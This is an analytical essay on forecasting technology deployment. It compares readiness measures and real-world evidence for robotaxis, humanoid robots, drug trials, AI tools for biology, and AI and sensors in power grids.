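Waymo's average safety record is good. The company calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

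The average combines cities with very different results, though. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. A forecast of Waymo's safety in San Francisco based on the Phoenix figure would have been much too optimistic.

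Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. If he's right, an index that gives its top score for human-level safety will predict wide use too early.

The freeway ban also shows a limit of TRLs. Waymo had carried passengers on California's freeways since November 2025, apart from the earlier pause, so an assessor could reasonably have rated the technology TRL 9. That rating would not have indicated that a regulator might stop the service.

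In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's permits, the company recalled all 950 of its cars, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. A forecaster who had scored Cruise's 2022 launch as a success would have been right about first use but wrong about whether the service would last.

### One forecast, several verdicts

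Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that "driverless taxis will arrive by 2020". Waymo took its first paying passengers in Arizona in December 2018, but with an employee at the wheel. If the forecast meant rides for the public with nobody at the wheel, it came true in October 2020, about two months before the deadline.

If the forecaster meant a service in many cities, the predicted date was about five years too early. By 2026, Waymo operated in 13 areas and Baidu's Apollo Go in more than ten Chinese cities.

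If "arrive" meant making up a large share of travel, nobody yet knows how wrong the forecast was. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 total less than 0.01% of that. A service that started with a 0.01% share and doubled it every year would take ten years to reach 10%.

I think service in many cities is the most useful of these outcomes for judging the 2010s forecasts, because the companies promised a business rather than a demonstration. By that standard, they had the right technology, but their forecasts were several years too early. Anyone who sold their car or cancelled a railway because of the forecasts was relying on the last outcome, which is still far away.

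### KPMG's ranking of countries

The consultancy KPMG asked a different question: which countries were best prepared for driverless vehicles? Its index combines 28 measures for 30 countries and jurisdictions. To put the measures on the same footing, it rescales each one from 0 for the lowest country to 1 for the highest:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The measures form four groups, or "pillars", each worth a quarter of the total. The pillars contain different numbers of measures, so a single measure counts for more in a pillar with fewer of them.

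| Pillar | Measures | Weight of each measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and legislation | 7 | 3.6% | Rules on driverless vehicles, government-funded pilots |
| Technology and innovation | 9 | 2.8% | Patents, company headquarters, electric car sales |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 5%, or 2.5% for two of them | Charging stations, road quality, broadband |
| Consumer acceptance | 6 | 4.2% | People living near test areas, use of ride-hailing |

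Under these weights, a country's charging stations oddly count for more than its rules on driverless vehicles. KPMG reasonably included charging because it expected most driverless vehicles to be electric, but a taxi company can build its own chargers, while it depends on the government for traffic laws. Only eight of the 28 measures, with about 26% of the total weight, are specifically about driverless vehicles. The rest cover things like digital skills and 4G access, so rich, well-run countries tend to score highly whatever they do about driverless cars.

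By late 2026, three of the 30 (the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates) had well-established taxi services that carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The table compares them with KPMG's top three.

| Country | Overall rank | Policy | Technology | Infrastructure | Consumers | Established driverless taxis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 1 | No, but shuttles on set routes |
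| Netherlands | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 7 | No |
| Norway | 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 5 | No |
| United States | 4 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 8 | 22 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| China | 20 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 16 | Yes |

The three countries with driverless taxis have an average rank of 10.7, compared with 15.5 for countries picked at random, but three random countries would do at least as well about 17% of the time. If Singapore's shuttles also count, the average improves to 8.25, and four random countries would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The index therefore looks either weak or fairly good, depending on whether shuttles are included.

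The index's biggest error was underrating China, partly because KPMG divided the numbers of companies and patents and the amount of investment by population. The United States had 420 driverless vehicle companies, 44% of all those KPMG tracked, but scored only 0.12 for companies per person, because Israel had 84 companies and far fewer people. China scored 0.002. Dividing by population makes sense for comparing how innovative countries are, but a driverless taxi service needs only one capable company and a city that allows it. By August 2024, Baidu had 400 cars running in Wuhan without staff on board.

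Another problem with the technology pillar is that countries can deploy vehicles developed abroad. KPMG found no driverless vehicle patents in the Emirates and ranked the country 22nd for technology, but Abu Dhabi let foreign companies bring in their cars. The average technology rank of the three countries with driverless taxis is 14.7, barely better than expected by chance.

With 28 measures and only three places with established driverless taxis, some measure will always appear predictive in hindsight. China scored 0.93 for government-funded pilots and 0.99 for the use of ride-hailing, both of which seem relevant to a taxi service. But five places had full marks for pilots (Canada, the Czech Republic, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), and none of them is among the three. Finland had the highest score for ride-hailing.

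KPMG's index covers buses and trucks as well as taxis, is meant mainly for public officials, and gives no date for deployment, so KPMG could fairly say that it never set out to predict taxi deployment. The index also defines a driverless vehicle as one that can do everything a conventional vehicle can without human help, which is Level 5. No country has Level 5 vehicles, so the ranking remains untested under KPMG's own definition.

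A ranking of cities would probably have been more useful. KPMG noted that American work on driverless vehicles happened mainly at state and city level. Its report profiles five cities, including Detroit and Pittsburgh but not Phoenix, where Waymo had been testing since 2017.

### Factory, warehouse and humanoid robots

Factory and warehouse robots have been in routine use for much longer than driverless vehicles. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots installed in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. Over half of them were installed in China. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses.

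Most of these machines do a narrow job in a place designed for it, such as welding the same joint or carrying shelves across a mapped floor, and are at TRL 9 for that job. This doesn't mean that robots that can handle unfamiliar objects are nearly ready. In 2020, AI Watch rated such robots at TRL 3 for use in the home.

Humanoid robots are supposed to fill that gap, because a machine shaped like a person could in principle use tools and spaces built for people. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025, roughly one for every 40 industrial robots installed the year before. Many went to laboratories, schools and public shows, so the number at work was lower.

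In January 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2028 fewer than 100 companies would take humanoid robots beyond a proof of concept in manufacturing and supply chains, and that fewer than 20 would use them in production. This is a better forecast than a position on the hype cycle because it includes a date and specific numbers, so it can be proved wrong. However, it lacks a probability, and checking it will require deciding what counts as "production".

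It can be hard to decide whether a robot has reached operational use. The American company Figure put humanoid robots in a BMW factory in South Carolina, where Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over about 11 months. It then retired those robots in favour of a newer model. They had done real work for a customer, which satisfies most definitions of first operational use, but the factory did not come to depend on them.

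Another American company, Agility Robotics, has had humanoid robots in a Georgia warehouse under a commercial contract since 2024. In late 2025 it announced that the robots had moved 100,000 plastic crates. That is about 200 a day, a very light load for a warehouse.

Whether a robot moves from a pilot to routine use probably depends more on its reliability than on what it can do in a demonstration. Suppose a robot handles 300 crates an hour and succeeds 99% of the time, so someone has to help it three times an hour. That is manageable in a pilot, where the manufacturer's engineers are nearby, but unworkable on a night shift with 50 robots and one supervisor. At 99.9%, each robot needs help about once every three hours, but the supervisor still gets 15 calls an hour.

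A buyer or forecaster should therefore ask how often people step in, whether the manufacturer's staff are still on site, and whether the customer has ordered more robots for a second building. Repeat orders are particularly good evidence, because the customer has already seen the robots fail.

### Roads and warehouse floors

Experience with driverless cars suggests that rare situations will take much longer to solve than ordinary ones. In 2020, KPMG's transport lead in the Netherlands expected such "edge cases" to hold back self-driving cars on public roads. Six years later, Waymo's cars could handle most city traffic but still drove into construction zones. Humanoid robots will face their own edge cases, such as a torn box or a wet floor, and a good demonstration will include few of them.

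Driverless vehicles and robots may also rely on hidden human help. Waymo's remote staff can step in when a car has a problem, and Reimer says of the industry that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes". A remote operator can also guide a humanoid robot. If each robot has its own operator, the company has only moved the worker, and the number of robots in use is weak evidence of how capable they are.

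Regulators usually have less control over the deployment of warehouse robots than of driverless cars. A state agency can take driverless cars off every freeway in California, even after incidents that hurt nobody, because other drivers never agreed to share the road with them. Workplace safety law applies in a warehouse, but the owner usually doesn't need a public permit for each new robot, and a failure in one building doesn't necessarily stop the robots in another.

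Warehouse owners can also change the building by putting up a fence, repainting the floor or buying crates of a single size, whereas Waymo has to cope with whatever a road crew leaves on Route 101. Once humanoids work reliably, they could therefore spread through warehouses faster than robotaxis have spread through cities.

But the freedom to redesign a building also helps the humanoid's competitors. A robotaxi mainly competes with a human driver, who needs wages and sleep. A humanoid competes with people, but also with conveyor belts, fixed arms and wheeled robots, which are often cheaper and more reliable in a building arranged to suit them. Owners therefore have less reason to buy a humanoid the more they redesign the floor for machines.

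Homes are more like roads than warehouses. Every floor plan is different, owners won't rebuild their kitchens for a robot, and small children may be nearby. A few years of reliable work in warehouses would be encouraging, but it would be a limited guide to performance in homes, just as Waymo's record in Phoenix was a limited guide to its performance in San Francisco.

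## Drugs and biological research

Drug companies must take each drug through a series of human trials, called phases, and then a regulator's review before they can sell it. The phases work as a readiness index, since a drug in Phase 3 is closer to use than one in Phase 1. Analysts have counted how often drugs pass each phase, using thousands of cases, but no one has done that on a similar scale for TRLs.

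### The phases and their success rates

Researchers first test a new drug on cells and animals. The medical review *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the three phases of human trials that follow, and *Revolutionizing clinical trials* gives the usual size of Phase 1 as 20 to 80 people. The success rates below come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) and cover 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023.

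| Stage | What happens | Share that move on | Chance of approval on entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | A few people, often healthy volunteers, take rising doses, mainly to check safety | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase 2 | A small trial in patients looks for the right dose and for signs that the drug works | 28.0% | 14.1% |
| Phase 3 | A larger trial tests the chosen dose in patients | 55.0% | 50.5% |
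| Review | A regulator examines the results and decides | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The last column multiplies the success rates of all the stages that remain. For a drug entering Phase 1, the calculation is:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067

That is about one in 15. The table also gives a measured distance between the steps, which TRLs lack. Passing Phase 1 roughly doubles a drug's chance of approval, and passing Phase 2 multiplies it by about three and a half.

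The 6.7% applies to a drug's use against one disease. If a company tests a drug on three cancers and wins approval for one, the count includes one success and two failures, even though the drug reaches the market. A drug's chance of reaching the market for at least one disease is therefore higher.

The figure also combines the rates for each phase over the same ten years, rather than following one group of drugs from start to finish, much as a life expectancy combines this year's death rates at every age. Many of the drugs in Phase 3 in 2015 had passed Phase 1 years earlier, when more drugs did. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) think phase-by-phase calculations can be biased, so in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* they compared the number of drugs entering Phase 1 at large companies with the number that won a first American approval.

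Trials also take a long time. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 8.9 years for 2024, so plans based on that figure could easily be a year out. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

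### Why this record is more useful than the one for TRLs

Assessors can disagree about whether a test took place in a "relevant environment", but it's fairly easy to establish whether a company has started a Phase 3 trial, because public registries list trials. A regulator's approval also has a date.

Unlike the NASA transition times, the record also includes failures, and it covers thousands of programmes instead of a few dozen. Chancellor's data cover 10,954 programmes. *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States* reports that MIT's Project ALPHA has published estimates based on more than 55,000 programmes from 2000 to 2020. *Need for NAMs*, a review of drug failures, found 25 publications with failure rates for drugs that entered trials from 1963 onward.

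There are enough cases for a forecaster to compare a drug with others for the same type of disease, rather than with all drugs. In Chancellor's data, the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 is eventually approved ranges from 4.5% for respiratory diseases to 19.1% for blood diseases, and is 4.7% for cancer.

However, the steps of this ladder have changed over time. More than 75% of drugs passed Phase 1 in 2006–08, compared with under 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor thinks the rate fell because companies, which used to treat Phase 1 as a safety check on healthy volunteers, now often enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works. They can then abandon a weak drug before paying for a larger trial. Passing Phase 1 may therefore be stronger evidence that a drug works than it was in 2006.

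The overall chance of approval has fallen too, from 10.4% in a 2014 analysis to 9.6%, 7.9% and now 6.7%. Anyone still using the familiar 10% figure will expect about 50% more approvals than the latest rate implies.

Companies also drop drugs they don't expect to sell, and Chancellor calls poor market potential a leading cause. The success rates therefore reflect business decisions as well as biology, which makes them less useful for estimating how often drugs work but more useful for forecasting deployment.

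Approval is still closer to first operational use than to diffusion. It allows doctors to prescribe a drug, but how many patients take it also depends on its price, competing drugs and whether insurers will pay for it.

### Whether AI changes the odds

Companies now use AI to choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and to design molecules that act on it. The first evidence from trials of these drugs was encouraging. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of drugs from companies built around AI passed Phase 1.

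*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review of the field, gives a Phase 2 success rate of about 40% for AI-discovered drugs and describes it as in line with historical averages. That comparison depends on the average used, since 40% is well above Chancellor's 28%. The 40% figure must also be based on very few drugs, because 67 of the 75 AI-discovered drugs that had entered trials since 2015 were still in them in 2023, mostly in Phases 1 and 2.

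*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a newer count. It compares AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, well above the rate for the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 for a comparison.

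If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 75% and changed nothing else, a drug's chance of approval on entering trials would be:

0.750 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.106

That would be a large improvement on 6.7%, worth a lot of money to a company with many drugs in development, though about nine in ten drugs would still fail.

Roland points out that if AI were only helping weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them should fail in Phase 2, and they don't. This is a good argument, but AI may not have caused the whole difference. Bender and colleagues, cited in the review of cancer drugs, note that most AI programmes work with established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's data fit this objection, since the largest share of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Researchers using older methods might also do well in Phase 1 with the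 same targets.

Another reason for caution is that about 75% of the whole industry's drugs passed Phase 1 in 2006–08, long before modern AI. If AI companies are more likely to run a traditional safety trial while their competitors use Phase 1 to weed out drugs that don't work, the AI drugs will pass more often even if they are no better. Roland's comparison accounts for company size but, as far as the article describes it, not for trial design.

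Chance is less of a concern than Roland's description of the cohort as "relatively small" might suggest. If the cohort had 40 programmes, a 75% success rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 86%, which is entirely above the industry's 47.3%. With ten programmes, the range would extend below 47.3%.

### Whether AI saves time

The evidence for faster work before trials comes largely from the companies themselves. Insilico Medicine (2026), which designs drugs with generative AI, reports that it takes 12 to 18 months on average to choose a candidate for formal preclinical testing, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules for each programme. The speed is plausible, but the average excludes any programmes that the company abandoned before choosing a candidate. Only 13 of Insilico's 31 candidates had received permission to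 start human trials, though some of the others may be recent.

Taken at face value, Insilico's figures mean that AI would save one to three years of early work. Traditional early work plus ten years of clinical development would take 12.5 to 14 years, so AI would cut the total by about 8% to 21%.

Trials themselves don't seem to be getting shorter. Scientific Computing World argues that AI has barely affected clinical timelines or failure rates, and quotes the chemist Peter Coveney, who stresses how much a drug has to go through after discovery. Brian O'Dwyer, who runs clinical development at IQVIA, is more hopeful, suggesting in Applied Clinical Trials that AI could shorten the gaps between trials by helping companies prepare earlier for the next one. That may happen, but the gaps grew in 2025.

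Science Friday's *AI Was Supposed To Discover New Drugs. Where Are They?* reported in October 2025 that regulators had not approved any AI-designed drug. This is weak evidence about what current AI can do, because the drugs now in late trials came from AI systems from several years ago, and today's systems are much better. A forecaster who waits for a solid Phase 3 record will be judging tools that are about a decade old. For now, the best estimate is probably the ordinary base rate, with a modest increase for Phase 1.

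### Rentosertib

Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, is an example of how to apply that base rate. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico used AI to pick the drug's target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule.

In a Phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses of a drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine reports that, on average, patients on the highest single dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. But each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Picking out the best of three dose groups also tends to exaggerate the drug's effect a little.

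In July 2026, Insilico announced a Phase 3 trial that is due to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. The first patient received the treatment on 9 September, according to the company's announcement "Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3" (September 2026). In that announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would mean between late 2029 and late 2030.

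This timing looks reasonable. If enrolment takes the recent average of 16 months, the last patient will finish treatment in early 2029. That leaves 8 to 20 months for the analysis and review, though 8 would be tight.

Whether things will "go well" is uncertain. Across all diseases, drugs entering Phase 3 have about a 50% chance of approval. Respiratory drugs do worse overall, with a 4.5% chance of approval from Phase 1, compared with 6.7% for all drugs. Rentosertib's chance from Phase 3 would therefore range from about 34%, if this disadvantage arises entirely from Phase 3 onward, to about 50%, if it arises entirely before Phase 3.

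Another reason to lower the estimate is that rentosertib has passed only a small version of Phase 2, the hardest stage. According to Springer Nature Communities, Insilico planned to discuss a larger and longer Phase 2b trial with regulators after Phase 2a, but the company's own account of the drug's progress goes directly from Phase 2a to Phase 3. This puts rentosertib somewhere between a drug entering Phase 2 (14%) and one entering Phase 3 (50%). Some other drugs in Chancellor's data probably also skipped Phase 2b, which makes the adjustment smaller. One in three seems a fair starting estimate.

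Pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 2 trial of 103 patients but failed in Phase 3 in 2023.

AI doesn't seem to have made rentosertib's trials unusually quick either. Phase 2 began in China in April 2023, according to GEN, a biotechnology news site. Phase 3 started more than three years later, although each Phase 2 patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Phase 1 began in early 2022, so approval in 2029 or 2030 would mean about eight years of clinical development. That is faster than the 2025 median of ten years, but it assumes that nothing goes wrong.

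### Research tools that need no approval

AI tools for biological research can spread much faster than drugs, because scientists can use them without first proving to a regulator that they work. The best-known example is protein structure prediction software, which calculates a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2 for free in July 2021. By October 2024, when two of its creators won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, more than two million people in 190 countries had used it, according to the prize committee. That took a little over three years, about as long as rentosertib took to go from the start of Phase 2 to the start of Phase 3.

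The two million users include anyone who tried the software once. The figure is impressive, but it doesn't measure what share of the biologists who could benefit from the software use it regularly.

Other tools can be just as easy to obtain. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that researchers can open advanced protein design models in a web browser, and may be able to use the results without getting a licence or reporting to anyone. But some developers restrict access. DeepMind, for example, offers its protein design system AlphaProteo only to selected researchers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A forecast of how far such a tool will spread therefore has to account for the developer's decision about access as well as how well the tool works.

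Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments and software helps choose the next one, will probably spread more slowly, because a laboratory has to buy the machines, find space for them and adapt its methods, much as a warehouse does. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes biological work as increasingly automated. Insilico has used an AI-driven automated laboratory to study the effects of blocking TNIK. Neither example shows how many laboratories work this way.

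Published counts more often measure how many tools exist than how widely people use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), for instance, charts a rising number of biological AI tools. That is evidence of activity among developers, but a tool with no users adds as much to the count as a popular one.

Rapid adoption of research tools also doesn't imply rapid approval of the drugs they help to find. Even if every drug laboratory used structure prediction, a new drug would still have to pass all three phases of clinical trials. Regulators may also examine the tools indirectly. Roland reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued draft guidance on how companies should use AI in their submissions.

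### The index of biological tools

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools in 2025. It resembles a readiness index, except that a mature and widely available tool gets a more worrying rating. It is meant to help governments decide which tools to examine for possible misuse.

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method in six steps. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and searched for examples. They found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57 of the most advanced, choosing a varied set. They then looked at the field as a whole, including where and when developers had released the tools. In the fifth step they gave each tool two ratings, one for capabilities relevant to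 misuse and one for maturity and availability. Finally, they combined the two into a composite score with three levels of recommended action:

| Level | Recommendation | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action | 15 | 26% |
| – | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Zakaria's presentation doesn't give the formula for the composite, and the choice of formula could change the results. Suppose capability and availability were each rated from 1 to 5. A very capable tool that almost nobody can obtain might score 5 and 1, while a moderately capable and moderately available one might score 3 and 3. Adding the ratings gives both tools a 6. Multiplying them gives 5 and 9, which puts the second tool ahead, and taking the higher rating puts the first one ahead. The best formula depends on whether the main worry is what a tool can do now or what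 would happen if its developer released it.

Some of the results are also less precise than they look because they are based on few tools. The 2026 safety report cites a finding that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, or eight of 13, were fully open source. One more or one fewer open-source tool would change that figure by almost eight percentage points.

The index doesn't forecast anything that outsiders could check. It gives no date by which a tool will become more capable or more widely used, and no probability that someone will misuse it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes existing assessments of this kind as "mostly static and descriptive". Outsiders can't re-rate the tools either, because the index doesn't name them, as Manlangit and colleagues point out. They interpret this as a deliberate precaution. It is a sensible one, but it means only the assessors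 and people they trust can test the scores.

One test of the scores would be whether the maturity and availability ratings predict which tools researchers adopt over the next two years. This would be better than testing the scores against misuse, which is rare and which governments are trying to prevent. RAND is building an observatory that will rate new tools as they appear and give early warnings. If it keeps its old scores with their dates, it could run the adoption test without publishing the tools' names.

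## Power grids and other critical infrastructure

Companies that run power grids, water systems and nuclear plants often wait years before installing technology that already works elsewhere. A utility usually has to convince its engineers and its regulator first, whereas a biologist could try AlphaFold the day it came out.

### Advice, control and cost

The risk depends largely on whether the technology advises an operator or controls equipment. A bad forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand does no harm if an operator notices the mistake. Software that opens switches or adds chlorine to drinking water can do damage before anyone checks its decision. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.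 "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment.

False alarms matter more when an AI system controls equipment than when it only advises operators. Suppose a utility has 1,000 generators and ten will fail next month. An AI system flags nine of them, but also flags about 5% of the healthy ones, or roughly 50, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. The alarms may still be useful as advice, because 50 unnecessary inspections could cost less than nine breakdowns. But if the system could shut generators down by itself, it would turn off roughly 50 healthy ones.

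AI is also harder to certify when it controls equipment. A reactor's protection system acts when a measurement passes a fixed limit, which engineers can test directly. It is much harder to show that a trained model will act correctly in every situation. CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT.

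Long equipment lives also slow deployment. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, about 5% are replaced each year. A better controller would then take ten years to reach half the system, even if every buyer chose it. Older equipment often lacks standard data formats too, so its owner may have to upgrade it before adding AI.

American utilities also generally need a state regulator's approval before they can charge customers for a large investment. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), an annual review by the federal energy regulator's staff, describes two recent decisions about meters. Kentucky Power had to show that its new meters wouldn't be "wasteful duplication", and the state will still review the spending later. Rhode Island approved new meters but capped the capital costs that the utility could recover. It also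 excluded the data management system from the rate base, the investment on which a utility earns a return. A similar decision about AI software could make a utility prefer to spend on transformers.

Liability is harder to measure. If an operator follows an AI recommendation and wrecks a turbine, the utility, the software company and the equipment maker may blame each other. CISA and its partners tell owners to define these responsibilities in advance and say that humans are ultimately responsible for safety.

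### Smart meters

A smart meter records electricity use at least hourly and sends the data to the utility at least daily. The Italian utility Enel began installing about 30 million remotely read meters in 2001, so the technology was at TRL 9 well before most Americans had one. FERC gives these figures for the United States:

| End of year | Smart meters (millions) | Share of all meters |
|---|---|---|
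| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7% |
| 2009 | 12.8 | 8.7% |
| 2011 | 37.3 | 25.8% |
| 2014 | 58.5 | 40.5% |
| 2017 | 78.9 | 51.9% |
| 2020 | 103.1 | 64.6% |
| 2023 | 128.4 | 76.8% |

Smart meters passed 10% of US electricity meters in about 2010, half in 2017 and three-quarters in 2023. They spread fastest after the Recovery Act, the 2009 economic stimulus law, which helped pay for about 16 million of them.

A forecaster who drew a logistic curve through the 2007 and 2011 shares, with a ceiling of 100%, would have predicted a 50% share in early 2014, more than three years too soon. Temporary federal funding had contributed to that burst by bringing forward some purchases.

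Regional shares also differ widely from the national average. In 2023 the share was 90.1% in Arkansas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas but only 25.4% in New England, although the meters worked equally well in both regions. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), quoted in Daily Energy Insider's *Nearly half US electricity customers now use smart meters*, says state laws and regulation often drive such differences, because some states require regulators to approve how utilities recover the cost.

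Older meters slowed the adoption of smart meters in some places. According to EIA's *Nearly half of all U.S. electricity customers have smart meters*, one-way meters, which can only send readings, were more common before 2013. Utilities with these meters already didn't have to send someone to every house, so switching to smart meters saved them less. Kentucky Power still has one-way meters and doesn't expect to finish replacing them until the end of 2029.

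But one-way meters didn't always slow the adoption of smart meters. Rural electric cooperatives adopted one-way meters early because their customers live far apart, then moved to smart meters faster than the rest of the industry. NRECA's *AMI Deployment Update* (2025), from the cooperatives' trade association, reports that the cooperatives' smart-meter share rose from 48% in 2013 to 84% in 2023. A forecaster would have needed to know what each utility stood to gain from smart meters, as well as which meters it already had.

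### Synchronised grid sensors

Phasor measurement units are sensors that measure voltage and current on the grid, usually 30 to 60 times a second. They use satellite signals to time each measurement to within a microsecond, so operators can compare conditions at the same instant in places hundreds of miles apart. Older monitoring systems often report only every four to six seconds.

Robertson and Boston date the first article on phasor measurements to 1983. Phadke and Bi (2018), in *Phasor measurement units, WAMS, and their applications in protection and control*, trace the sensor to work on computer-based relays, which disconnect faulty lines automatically. By 1996 the technology was practical enough for engineers to write a standard for it. A conference paper from Virginia Tech, *Synchronized phasor measurements and the "SYNCHROPHASOR" standard*, explained that they wrote it because they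 thought the technology was "about to take off".

Deployment didn't take off for another 13 years or so. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Progress, Next Steps on Improving the Reliability* (2016) counts only about 166 networked sensors in North America in 2009, all research-grade.

The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), an industry group, explained part of the problem in its *Synchrophasor Technology Roadmap* (2009). There were too few sensors for anyone to develop highly valuable uses, and without such uses utilities had little reason to buy sensors. No company would sell the most advanced software commercially because it had too few potential users.

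Public funding through the Recovery Act ended the deadlock. The projects cost the government and industry about $358 million and added 1,380 networked sensors. By 2016, the transmission systems they covered served about 88% of US electricity demand. That figure is the share of demand served by those systems, not the share of substations with a sensor.

The 2009 roadmap also contains a rare set of forecasts that can be compared with what happened. NASPI's leaders each estimated how many networked sensors the two largest American grids would have. For 2014, the middle forecast was 400 to 600 in each, or 800 to 1,200 altogether. NASPI's *Synchrophasor Technology Fact Sheet*, from October 2014, puts the number at almost 1,700. That count includes Canada and Texas, which the forecasts left out, but the forecasts were still probably too low. The leaders knew that stimulus money might be available,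 but not how much they would get. By 2011, the group's project manager expected the rollout to take at most half as long as planned, according to the Department of Energy's case study *NASPI and Synchrophasor Technologies*.

The same experts were too optimistic about control. They predicted that operators would routinely use the sensors' data to control local equipment automatically by 2014, and to do so across wide areas by 2019. But T&D World's *The Pulse of the Grid* (December 2013) reported that only one network in the western United States, the Bonneville Power Administration's, was designed to take split-second control actions. The 2014 fact sheet still listed automatic control among the "more advanced applications".

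Analysis after disturbances progressed much more. Investigators needed several months to collect the data after the 2003 Northeast blackout, but only hours after a disturbance in 2011. A forecaster who counted only sensors would have missed the gap between these two uses.

### How far AI had come by 2026

AI has the same gap. Utilities have long used it routinely to forecast demand, and by 1998, 35 of them in the United States and Canada were using a neural network program for this. Today's models are far better, but the operator's role has changed less, and the forecast still helps a person decide which power stations to run.

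Utilities can also buy AI systems that predict when equipment will fail, and some manufacturers build AI into their devices. It is unclear how many utilities rely on such tools and how many are only trying them. There seems to be no official count of AI in control rooms like the one for smart meters. CISA and its partners list AI uses for each layer of an industrial plant, from sensors up to office networks. Because the list combines "established and potential" uses, it is good evidence of what engineers consider feasible but not of adoption. CISA and its partners also report that predictive models typically work close to the equipment and large language models in business systems.

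Nuclear plants fit that pattern. By 2025, California's Diablo Canyon plant was using generative AI to search technical documents, not to run the reactor.

AI directly controls equipment in some industries. In 2022, an AI controller ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant in a 35-day pilot, and the owner adopted it for regular use the following year. However, a distillation column is much smaller and more contained than a regional grid, and no American grid operator appears to let a trained model run its transmission system unsupervised.

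### The nuclear regulator's levels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set out five levels of AI autonomy in NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023:

| Level | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1: Insight | Helps with planning or office work that can't affect the plant's safety, security or control |
| 2: Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect them, which a person checks and carries out |
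| 3: Operation | Makes decisions and acts, with a person supervising |
| 4: Fully autonomous | Operates without human intervention or oversight |

Like the SAE levels for cars, the NRC's autonomy levels describe how work is divided between people and machines, not how close a system is to use. A reactor designed to run itself would be Level 4 even if it existed only on paper. The NRC sensibly uses the levels to suggest how much scrutiny a system may need.

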